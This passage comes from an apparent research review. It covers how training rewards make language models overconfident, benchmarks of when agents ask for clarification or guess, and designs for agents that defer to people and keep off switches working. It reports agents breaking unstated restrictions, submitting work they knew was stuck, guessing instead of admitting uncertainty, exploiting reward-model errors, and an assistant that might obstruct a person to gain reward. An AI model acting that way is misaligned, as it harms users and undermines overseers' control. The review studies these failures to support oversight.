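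Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining produces good calibration. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual text, which is a proper scoring rule. If the model assigned too much total probability to its high-probability outputs, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, and training would already have made that change.

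Rewarding a model for right answers can make its outputs more certain than the evidence warrants. Suppose the evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. A model that gives each answer in those proportions is right 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time, while a model that always gives the first is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100% without any new evidence, and the model's uncertainty collapses, at least in its outputs.

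Researchers track how widely a model spreads its probability using entropy, −Σ p log p. In bits, the entropy is 0.97 for a 60/40 split, 0.08 for 99/1 and zero for certainty. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) notes that entropy generally falls as training converges. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes work by Cui and colleagues (2025) that relates this fall to the covariance between how probable an output already is and how much better than average it scores. When a model's most probable outputs also score highest, training makes them more probable still. Cui and colleagues found that adding a fixed penalty for low entropy isn't enough to stop this.

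A model with low entropy may still track its uncertainty. It can be almost certain to write the words "I'm 60% sure", so its stated confidence can be accurate even when its token probabilities are extreme. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that, after training on human feedback, models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

### Tests that reward guessing

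Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining overconfidence on how developers score models. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked use this kind of scoring. The tenth gives partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

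For an agent deciding whether to act, this is like replacing the +10/−50 plan with one worth +10 or 0. The agent should then always act, so it doesn't need to know how likely harm is.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. The +10/−50 plan breaks even at five in six, which corresponds to a penalty of 5.

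This account also helps separate the effects of incentives from those of limited computation. No model can decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, because the calculation would take too long, but "I don't know" is still a valid reply. Limited computation explains why the model doesn't know the answer, and a reward for guessing can explain why it gives one anyway.

### Changing the reward

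Damani and colleagues tested whether a different reward would fix this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. Answering required two particular paragraphs, and the researchers removed one of them from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model gave an answer and a confidence q, and earned

a − (q − a)²

where a is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With an honest q, an answer that has a probability p of being right earns p² on average, so the model does best to pick the answer most likely to be right and state its true confidence. Not every proper scoring rule would work here. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

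The researchers compared this with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and tested each model with and without instructions to reason about its uncertainty.

| Reward | Reasons about uncertainty | Tokens written | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | No | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong | Yes | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| With calibration | No | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
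| With calibration | Yes | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Changing the reward reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.28 with hardly any extra tokens, while more than doubling the tokens under the old reward reduced it by only 0.03. This model's overconfidence therefore came mostly from the reward used in training and only slightly from using too few tokens.

The model in the first row was right 63% of the time with an ECE of 0.37, which is what it would get by claiming certainty about every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50. Ordinary training still lowered the ECE on the task itself, from 0.53 to 0.37, because more of the model's confident answers were right. On the six other tests, where accuracy barely changed, ordinary training raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

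A model can retain some information about uncertainty that it doesn't express. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the conventionally trained model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A linear formula applied to the model's internal activations reached 0.65. Judging by stated confidence alone would therefore overstate how much of this information the model had lost.

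Even the calibrated model didn't always have coherent beliefs. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one could be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on the training task but often went above it on unfamiliar tests. A model that is 80% sure of each of two conflicting goals doesn't have a probability distribution over them, so the formulas for deciding when to ask don't apply to it directly.

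*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward and also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning. Good calibration can also reduce the computation needed. In *EpiCaR* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained for calibration answered each mathematics problem 10 times and combined the answers using its confidence in them. It did at least as well as a model trained with STaR that answered 30 times.

### Whether longer reasoning improves calibration

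Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tested six models trained to reason at length, and ordinary versions of the same models, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The printed results for two of the six models are identical, probably by mistake, so this count may be slightly off. On one trivia test, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary version, although their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

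The researchers then removed the parts of the reasoning where the model explored alternatives or backtracked. Its ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about as bad as with no reasoning (0.150). Removing the part where it assessed its own confidence raised the ECE only to 0.063. This supports the first of the two hypotheses about scarcity. These models seem to start from a single confident guess and need computation to find reasons to doubt it, so cutting their reasoning short leaves them too sure.

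Lacombe and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash how confident climate scientists were in statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They varied the model's reasoning budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens. As the budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the scientists' confidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. Accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning budget, peaked at 45.0% with a small one, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget.

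Yoon and colleagues asked models how sure they were of their own answers, while Lacombe and colleagues asked a model to predict other people's confidence. "Overconfident" in the second study therefore means that the model thought the scientists were surer than they were. The study didn't measure the model's confidence in its own predictions, so it could have made that mistake while doubting them. Yoon and colleagues also mostly compared models with different training, whereas Lacombe and colleagues varied the budget of a single model. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, calibration didn't reliably improve.

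Mei and colleagues' results explain some of the remaining conflict. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three levels of reasoning. On difficult science questions, going from the lowest level to the highest raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut the ECE by 5.5%. On obscure factual questions, where thinking can't supply a missing fact, accuracy hardly rose and the ECE got worse. Since the models became more confident in both cases, calibration improved only where accuracy rose faster than confidence. On questions the models got wrong at every level, more reasoning worsened o3-mini's ECE by 7 percentage points and Claude's by 2.

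How a model uses the extra computation also affects its calibration. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model the first copy's reasoning and asked it to look for flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) found in *Is That Your Final Answer?* that a larger compute budget increased models' confidence in their correct answers, which is desirable.

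The obscure factual questions are probably the closest comparison to an agent that is unsure what someone wants, since reasoning for longer could make the agent more confident without giving it any new evidence. Lacombe and colleagues likewise found that access to information mattered far more than reasoning. Letting a larger Gemini model search the web raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, though some searches may have found the scientists' published confidence ratings.

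### Smaller and compressed models

Developers often save memory by quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina et al., 2024) compared models before and after quantisation. According to the summary in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), the quantised models gave less probability to correct answers and their confidence matched their accuracy less well, especially on questions where the original model was already unsure. Other researchers have corrected this distortion after quantisation, which suggests that it is systematic.

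The evidence on model size is mixed. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improved calibration more in larger models. But in Lacombe and colleagues' climate test, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had almost no bias, while the 70-billion-parameter version was among the most overconfident models.

Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The reasoning version of Qwen2.5 in the trivia comparison is a distilled model, so distillation doesn't have to ruin calibration. But it also learned to reason at length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

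### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20, its rate is 50%. The October figures below accompany Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the firm published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

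| Model | Developer | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

The effort settings have different names, but high was the highest available for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). All four models are among the most capable in the world and had plenty of computation for a short factual question, so a shortage of computation is unlikely to explain a gap between 4% and 59%. Differences in training are a more plausible explanation, but the companies haven't published enough for anyone to check.

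At the other extreme, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page has listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%. The model has about a billion parameters and doesn't reason before answering. That result comes from an earlier version of the test, and a model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question. But it shows that a model using very little computation can still decline questions it can't answer correctly.

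The guessing rate doesn't measure calibration, because the test doesn't record how sure the models are. The firm's main score on the same test subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize declining. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever a model is more than 50% sure, so a model could guess often and still be following the scoring rule correctly. An assistant with that threshold would take far too much risk with the +10/−50 plan.

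### From facts to objectives

Nearly all this evidence concerns facts, where researchers know the correct answers. Measuring calibration about objectives would require knowing what many people really wanted and comparing it with a model's estimates of what they wanted. Using the reward from Damani and colleagues to train calibration about objectives would also require this knowledge, because the reward depends on whether each answer is right.

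A model that is well calibrated about facts may not be well calibrated about what a person wants. Damani and colleagues' best model had an expected calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.21 on other factual tests, and questions about a person's wishes are further from its training than any of those tests. The incentive to guess probably applies to a person's wishes too. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for requesting clarification, so a model trained to do well on such tests has no more reason to ask what a user meant than to admit that it doesn't know a date.

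## Testing whether trained models act on unclear goals

Researchers test how agents handle ambiguous requests by taking tasks the agents can already do, removing part of the instructions, and recording whether the agents ask for clarification, guess or stop.

### How often agents ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 500 real software problem reports in less detail. GPT-4o also played the user, answering questions only from the full report. When required to ask questions, models solved up to 74% more of the problems from the shortened reports than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its success rate on the full reports, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%.

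In a second experiment, the models could choose whether to ask a question. Each model saw full or shortened reports at random, with instructions that were either neutral or encouraged asking. Not asking about a shortened report counted as a missed question, and asking about a full report counted as a needless one.

| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong encouragement | Needless, strong encouragement |
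|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, while Deepseek asked less and Qwen still never asked. Of these five models, only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at telling the two kinds of report apart without asking more unnecessary questions. The figures cover only the first three turns, so they could miss questions from a model that explores the code first.

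Newer models ask for missing information more often, but the rate varies by model and benchmark. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three benchmarks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% to 97% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and Gemini 3 Flash in 0% to 50%. When no information was removed from the general tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on every task at least once in three attempts. With information missing, it did so on 47% of tasks without the questioning tool and 78% with it.

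These rates depend heavily on the setup. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 87% and 79% of runs on Pu and colleagues' simulated office tasks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, which used a selection of incomplete tasks from the same office benchmark, they asked in only 52% and 23% of sessions.

Agents do worse when they have to discover gaps in their information as they work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 database and programming tasks, each with three to five gaps that agents can find only as they explore. On the database tasks, success fell from 86–91% with full information to 5–39% when agents had to decide what to ask. An agent fails a task if it misses a single gap, which makes the fall look larger, so the share of gaps the agents asked about is more informative. That share was 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 61% for Claude Opus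 4.6.

The type of missing information also matters. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, using four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools). The agents finished the task and respected its restrictions in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, but in only 12.5% when the goal was missing.

When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents finished as often as before and broke a restriction every time. Only 34% of runs succeeded when the instructions mentioned the restrictions unclearly, and the agents still rarely asked for clarification. An agent that can finish its task may get no signal to check anything.

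Huang and colleagues also found that how often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 27% of incomplete runs with one harness and in 9% to 11% with the other three. Nobody answered the questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit of asking by substituting each agent's results on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would have raised success on tasks with missing goals from 12.5% to 36.6%. This estimate is probably too high because it assumes that the answer to one question gives the agent everything it lacks.

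### Failing to notice and failing to act

An agent may guess because it never noticed a second interpretation, or because it noticed one and went ahead anyway. Only the first case could be collapse, since an agent that noticed the second interpretation still has it available. *AmbiBench* (2026) found that phone-operating agents rarely ask questions, and says this is because they don't perceive the ambiguity, but counting questions can't rule out that they noticed it and went ahead anyway.

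Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared how often models recognise ambiguous questions with how often they ask for clarification. They gave ten older models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. When the models simply had to answer, none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

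The gap is real but smaller than those figures suggest. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they sometimes seemed to recognize ambiguity only because they tended to say yes. Asking about ambiguity may also have prompted them to look for it.

Models' internal activity gives evidence that doesn't depend on such a prompt. *FinInteract* (2026) trained linear classifiers on open models' activations as the models processed ambiguous financial questions, and the classifiers could identify the type of ambiguity. This also worked on versions of the models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, so the information seems to come from pretraining.

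Not every model uses that information well. In the same benchmark, GPT-4o scored 12.1 when it could only search and 4.6 when it could also ask questions, while GPT-5's score rose from 6.4 to 20.2. A weak model that doesn't ask questions may therefore be avoiding a tool it uses badly.

Both kinds of failure appear in the reasoning text that Trinh and colleagues examined. The GPT models rarely mentioned a gap and worked confidently from wrong beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned gaps often. An AI judge sorted the mistakes into three groups, one of which was alignment failures, and in 45% of Claude's alignment failures it recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Reasoning text is an incomplete record, however, because a model that doesn't mention a gap may still represent it internally, as the financial models did.

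Training can change this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. Prompting seems less effective. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to be useful.

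### What happens when the budget changes

If scarce computation causes collapse, agents should ask for clarification less when they have less computation, but the closest published test found the opposite. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort. The model asked for clarification less as effort rose, and very little above the low setting. Its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that the model spent the extra tokens composing an answer to its chosen interpretation rather than considering whether to ask.

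*AbstentionBench* (2025) cut off an open reasoning model, s1.1, at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, the model answered complete problems more accurately. On incomplete problems, it said that it couldn't answer just as often in one set and less often in another.

By contrast, *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports that raising Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's effort from medium to high increased the share of ambiguous situations it recognised while searching from 37.2% to 47.3%.

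The difference may lie in where the ambiguity is. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' questions were ambiguous as written, so the model had all the information it needed to notice the ambiguity before it started reasoning. A search agent learns that two people share a name only by searching. Trinh and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A small budget might therefore reduce asking because the agent never finds the gap, rather than because it drops an interpretation it had already considered.

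Asking users questions can also replace some of a model's reasoning. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant trained to ask better questions. After training, the assistant came closer to what users wanted while generating 1,420 fewer tokens per round. But training changed both the questions and the reasoning, so the result doesn't show how an unchanged model would respond to a tighter compute budget.

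Agents ask fewer questions when told that the user is busier. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 300 trials with different descriptions of the user. It asked 266 questions when the user was waiting to help, 241 when the user was working on other things, and 124 when the user was a busy executive. Part of the drop comes from following instructions, because the first description told the agent not to guess and the last told it to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure.

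No published experiment appears to independently vary computation, the penalty for asking, the stakes and the degree of ambiguity. Without such an experiment, researchers can't tell whether an agent stopped asking because it was short of computation, because the penalty for asking was high, or because little depended on the answer.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Suppose an assistant has to free space on a shared drive by deleting old project folders. Deleting a folder the user no longer needs earns 10 points. Deleting one she still needs loses 5 points if there is a backup and 50 if there isn't. Depending on the case, records show that she still needed none, one in ten, or half of similar folders. The assistant can delete the folder, leave it alone for 0 points, or ask her, which loses either 0 or 2 points. It knows all these numbers, so we can calculate what it should do.

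| Chance she needs the folder | Loss if deleted wrongly | Best value without asking | Value of asking, free | Value of asking, cost of 2 | Should it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 or 50 | 10 | 10 | 8 | No need |
| 10% | 5 | 8.5 | 9 | 7 | Only if free |
| 10% | 50 | 4 | 9 | 7 | Yes |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 5 | 3 | Yes |

The researcher then runs every combination with a small, medium and large token budget. Three budgets, two penalties for asking, two losses and three levels of ambiguity make 36 combinations. At 100 runs each, that is 3,600 runs per model, less than a fifth of the number in AM-Bench.

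The token budget has to cover everything the agent writes except questions to the user, because otherwise asking would always use up tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents with reasoning switched off compensated by taking more steps, so limiting reasoning alone might not make computation scarce. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) has a suitable prompt, which states a token budget and reports what remains after each step. The smallest budget should be enough to finish the job when the user's wishes are clear, because otherwise some agents will run out of tokens before they can ask.

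In the negotiations in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), models closed more deals when each turn included an urgent reminder than when it showed the seconds remaining. A control group should therefore get urgent wording with a large budget, to separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of the wording.

The correct choices in the table don't depend on the token budget, so any change in asking as the budget shrinks comes from the agent. The hypotheses predict different changes:

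| Hypothesis | Asking as the budget shrinks, if questions are free | If questions cost 2 points | Belief about the folder just before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity causes collapse | Falls | Falls | Moves towards certainty |
| Scarcity makes agents hand questions over | Rises | Rises less | Stays uncertain |
| Training habit decides | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | No consistent change |

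The row with a 10% chance and a loss of 50 has the same payoffs as the +10/−50 plan. It is the most revealing row because an agent that rounds 10% down to zero will delete the folder without asking, even when asking carries no penalty.

A researcher can measure the belief without influencing the agent by copying the run just before the agent acts and asking only the copy how likely it is that the user needs the folder. If the copy's answer is 10% but the original deletes the folder without asking, the agent has probably kept its uncertainty and failed to act on it. Asking copies from earlier points in the run too would show whether the agent had considered the alternative and then dropped it, or had never considered it.

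With an open model, researchers could also look for a signal of the ambiguity in its activations. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) describes how to test whether such a signal affects behaviour by changing the activity of a few neurons and checking whether the model switches from answering to abstaining.

The records should be in the opening instructions for half the runs, and in a file that the agent has to open for the other half. If a small budget reduces asking only when the records are in the file, the agent isn't reading them. If a small budget reduces asking in both halves, and the copies also become more certain, that would be good evidence of collapse.

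### Checking for recovery

Telling an agent the true goal late can test whether it is able to return to an interpretation it has set aside. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports a similar test, in which agents received the missing information partway through a task. On tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents that learned the goal after a tenth of the expected steps succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. This fell to 50% when they learned it after three tenths of the steps. Learning it after seven tenths didn't help, as agents succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 40% when they were never told.

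The agents may have accepted the correction but been unable to undo their work in the remaining steps, so these results don't show that they kept the wrong goal.

The folder experiment can remove that difficulty. After the assistant deletes half of a set of backed-up folders, it receives a fresh token allowance and a message from the user's colleague that is nine times as likely if the user still needs the folders as if she doesn't. An assistant that kept track of the 10% chance that she needs them should now raise it to 50%, stop deleting and ask. One that no longer considers that possibility will treat the message as irrelevant and keep deleting. If the user herself later says plainly that she needs the folders, the assistant's response would show whether it can recover at all.

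A language model has an advantage over an agent that deletes hypotheses from memory because it can reread the original records in its context. Long-running agents can lose this advantage when the harness replaces earlier text with a summary to save space. A researcher can check for this loss by repeating the recovery test with a summary containing only the statement that the user wants old folders deleted. If the assistant recovers with the full text but not with the summary, the harness has discarded the uncertainty, even if the model would have kept it.

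## Choosing a design that keeps deference affordable

A designer who wants a compute-bounded agent to keep deferring can reduce the compute the agent needs to track uncertainty about its objectives, or make it defer whether or not it is uncertain. Researchers have worked out designs of both kinds but have tested few of them outside small simulations.

### Learning a compact belief

The Minecraft assistant trained with AssistanceZero could not store a probability for each of more than 10^400 possible houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues had its neural network predict the house one block at a time. The building site has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air. The network gives a probability to each type at each location, so its belief about the whole house takes 11,000 numbers.

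Those probabilities are enough to judge a single move. A correct block earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, so placing a block that is right with probability p is worth 2p − 1 on average. But the probabilities don't capture how the locations are linked. If a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, each block has a 50% chance of being stone, just as it would in an even random mixture. The network can compensate because it recalculates every probability from the full history of the game. After the person places one stone block, it can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

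The network has four outputs, called heads. They suggest the assistant's next action, estimate the total future reward, predict the house, and predict the person's next action. A tree search plans by simulating sequences of moves, using the house prediction to estimate rewards and the action prediction to simulate the person's replies. The method extends AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess with a similar search but is given the rules and aim of the game.

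Training repeats a cycle:

1. The assistant plays with a simulated person on randomly chosen houses and picks its moves by tree search.
2. The action head learns to copy the search's choices, and the value head learns to predict the rewards that followed.
3. The remaining heads learn to predict the true house and the person's actual moves. An extra penalty stops the house predictions from fitting the latest houses too closely.
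4. The assistant plays new games with the improved network.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested assistants on 1,000 games with houses that were not in the training set. They compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm they had tuned for the task.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
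| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero, searching before each move | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row is the most relevant to a compute-bounded agent. The trained network did just as well without the search, so the developer can do most of the planning computation during training, and the assistant needs little for each move.

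Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for the human expert.

These results depend on an accurate simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people and found that simulations that only maximised reward predicted real moves badly. The most accurate simulations combined imitation with search. An assistant trained with a poor model of people could become confidently wrong, like Carey's robots.

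The game had no off switch, and a wrong block is easy to break, so the experiment doesn't test whether the assistant would wait before doing something irreversible. It does support the claim that an assistant can track uncertainty over a huge set of goals with little compute. A small change to the reward could also remove the assistant's reason to cooperate. In one PPO variant, the assistant earned reward only for its own actions. It helped slightly more, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might gain reward by preventing the person from building.

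### Treating one move as a signal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac save computation by having the robot learn the goal from a single move. In their block game, the person wants one of two shapes. One needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A robot that takes moves at face value may build the wrong shape whatever the person does. Their alternative has four steps:

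1. For each shape, work out what a person building alone would do.
2. Work out how a naive robot would respond if it assumed the person was building alone. This robot usually picks the best response but sometimes doesn't.
3. For each shape, find the move that would get the person the best result from the naive robot.
4. Assume that the real person chose her move in this way.

Suppose the robot initially gives the two-at-the-side shape a 25% probability. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1. With the moderate randomness used in the paper's plots, a person who wants that shape can expect 0.80 from placing her block at the side and −0.24 from placing it on top. A person who wants the other shape can expect 1.20 from the side and 1.76 from the top. The best move now depends on which shape she wants, so the robot can infer the shape from one move.

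The method gives the best strategy for the whole game if no two goals share a signalling move and signalling doesn't lower the payoff. The computation grows with the number of goals times the number of moves the person has times the number the robot has. With twenty of each, there are 8,000 combinations to check. But each goal needs its own signalling move, so there can't be more goals than moves. The Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and 10^400 goals, which is far too many goals to meet this condition.

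One objection is that people don't always choose their moves so carefully. If someone who wants the mixed shape absent-mindedly starts at the side, the robot becomes certain of the wrong goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, however accurate the model is, their robot responds more to people's actions than a naive one, which gives people more control. That is true in the block game, where the naive robot can ignore the right move, but the added responsiveness is less reassuring when a person makes a mistake and has no further turn to correct it.

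The robot would keep some doubt if it allowed for human mistakes. If it assumes that people make the wrong move 5% of the time, a move to the side raises the probability of the two-at-the-side shape from 25% to about 86%. The robot would still build the right shape, and would revise its estimate more readily if the game continued.

### Reward models that report uncertainty

Many AI developers train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an output, and then train the AI to score well on it. An ordinary reward model gives one score, but developers can instead train several models on the same task, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among their scores as a sign of uncertainty.

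In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of video clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles made AI systems less likely to exploit errors in the reward model but didn't eliminate the problem, because the members often made the same errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in later training, but separate pretraining takes more compute.

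Even an ensemble with independent members can miss a possible objective. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of picking up the harmful interpretation of the +10/−50 plan. All five will miss it 59% of the time, and their agreement will look like certainty. If the models share errors, they are more likely to all miss it.

Benavoli and colleagues use a Gaussian process instead, which was enough to make their simulated robot defer. Their examples use at most a hundred or so choices. The computation required by standard Gaussian-process methods grows with the cube of the amount of data, so a large assistant would need an approximation.

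Preferences between options reveal the order of a person's utilities but not their exact size. If someone says only that she prefers doing nothing to a harmful plan, the plan could be worth −5 or −50 to her. A reward model can therefore be uncertain where it should be and still misestimate the stakes. A designer needs other evidence to estimate them, such as how much risk the person would accept.

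### The price of too much uncertainty

A designer could try to make an agent defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this by giving a robot a noisy estimate of what a customer wanted and varying how uncertain the robot was after seeing it. The robot was most useful when its variance matched that of the true posterior. Any further uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful.

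The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. The person can veto harmful actions, but she can't approve a good one that the robot never proposes, and a robot choosing at random is less likely to propose it when there are more options. Suppose one action is worth 10, the rest are harmful, and the person blocks every harmful proposal. If the robot follows evidence that identifies the good action 80% of the time, the average value is 8. If it is so unsure that it ignores its evidence and proposes an action at random, the average is 5 with two actions and only 1 with ten.

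Inflated doubt also leads to needless questions. If the +10/−50 plan has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and asking lowers the payoff by 1, acting is worth 9.94 and asking 8.99. A robot that has raised that estimate to 10% will ask anyway.

### Saving memory without losing the dangerous cases

An agent with limited memory does better if it keeps the doubts that could change its decision. In an earlier example, an agent that stored its 90 most probable objectives lost all 100 of those under which its plan was harmful. It could instead merge objectives that give the plan similar payoffs, leaving one group under which the plan is harmless, with a probability of 90%, and one under which it is harmful, with 10%. These two entries lead to the same choice as all 190 objectives. A different decision may need different groups, so the agent should keep the original evidence where it can reread it.

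Merging by payoff protects unlikely, high-stakes objectives that random samples tend to miss, but not objectives the designer never included. For actions that are hard to reverse, a designer could reserve some probability for "none of the above" and assume a large loss in that case. This deliberately inflates uncertainty, so doing it for every choice would be wasteful.

The less payoff an agent loses by asking a question, the less doubt it has to preserve. If asking lowers the payoff by c, asking about the +10/−50 plan beats acting when the chance of harm is above c/50. That threshold is 2% when c is 1 and 0.2% when c is 0.1. An agent that has wrongly reduced the chance of harm from 10% to 1% would therefore act when c is 1 but ask when c is 0.1. Designers can lower c by letting the agent put several proposals in one message or do reversible work while it waits.

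A request to stop should also make the agent reconsider its objectives, as an earlier section proposed, but this helps only if the agent has kept alternative objectives or the evidence for them.

### Ranking deference above the task

All these measures depend on the agent keeping some of its uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, removes that dependence by rewarding deference directly. The agent has five separate scores, in order of priority:

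1. Deference, which is +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, which penalises actions that change how well other goals could be achieved.
5. The ordinary task reward, which has a fixed maximum size.

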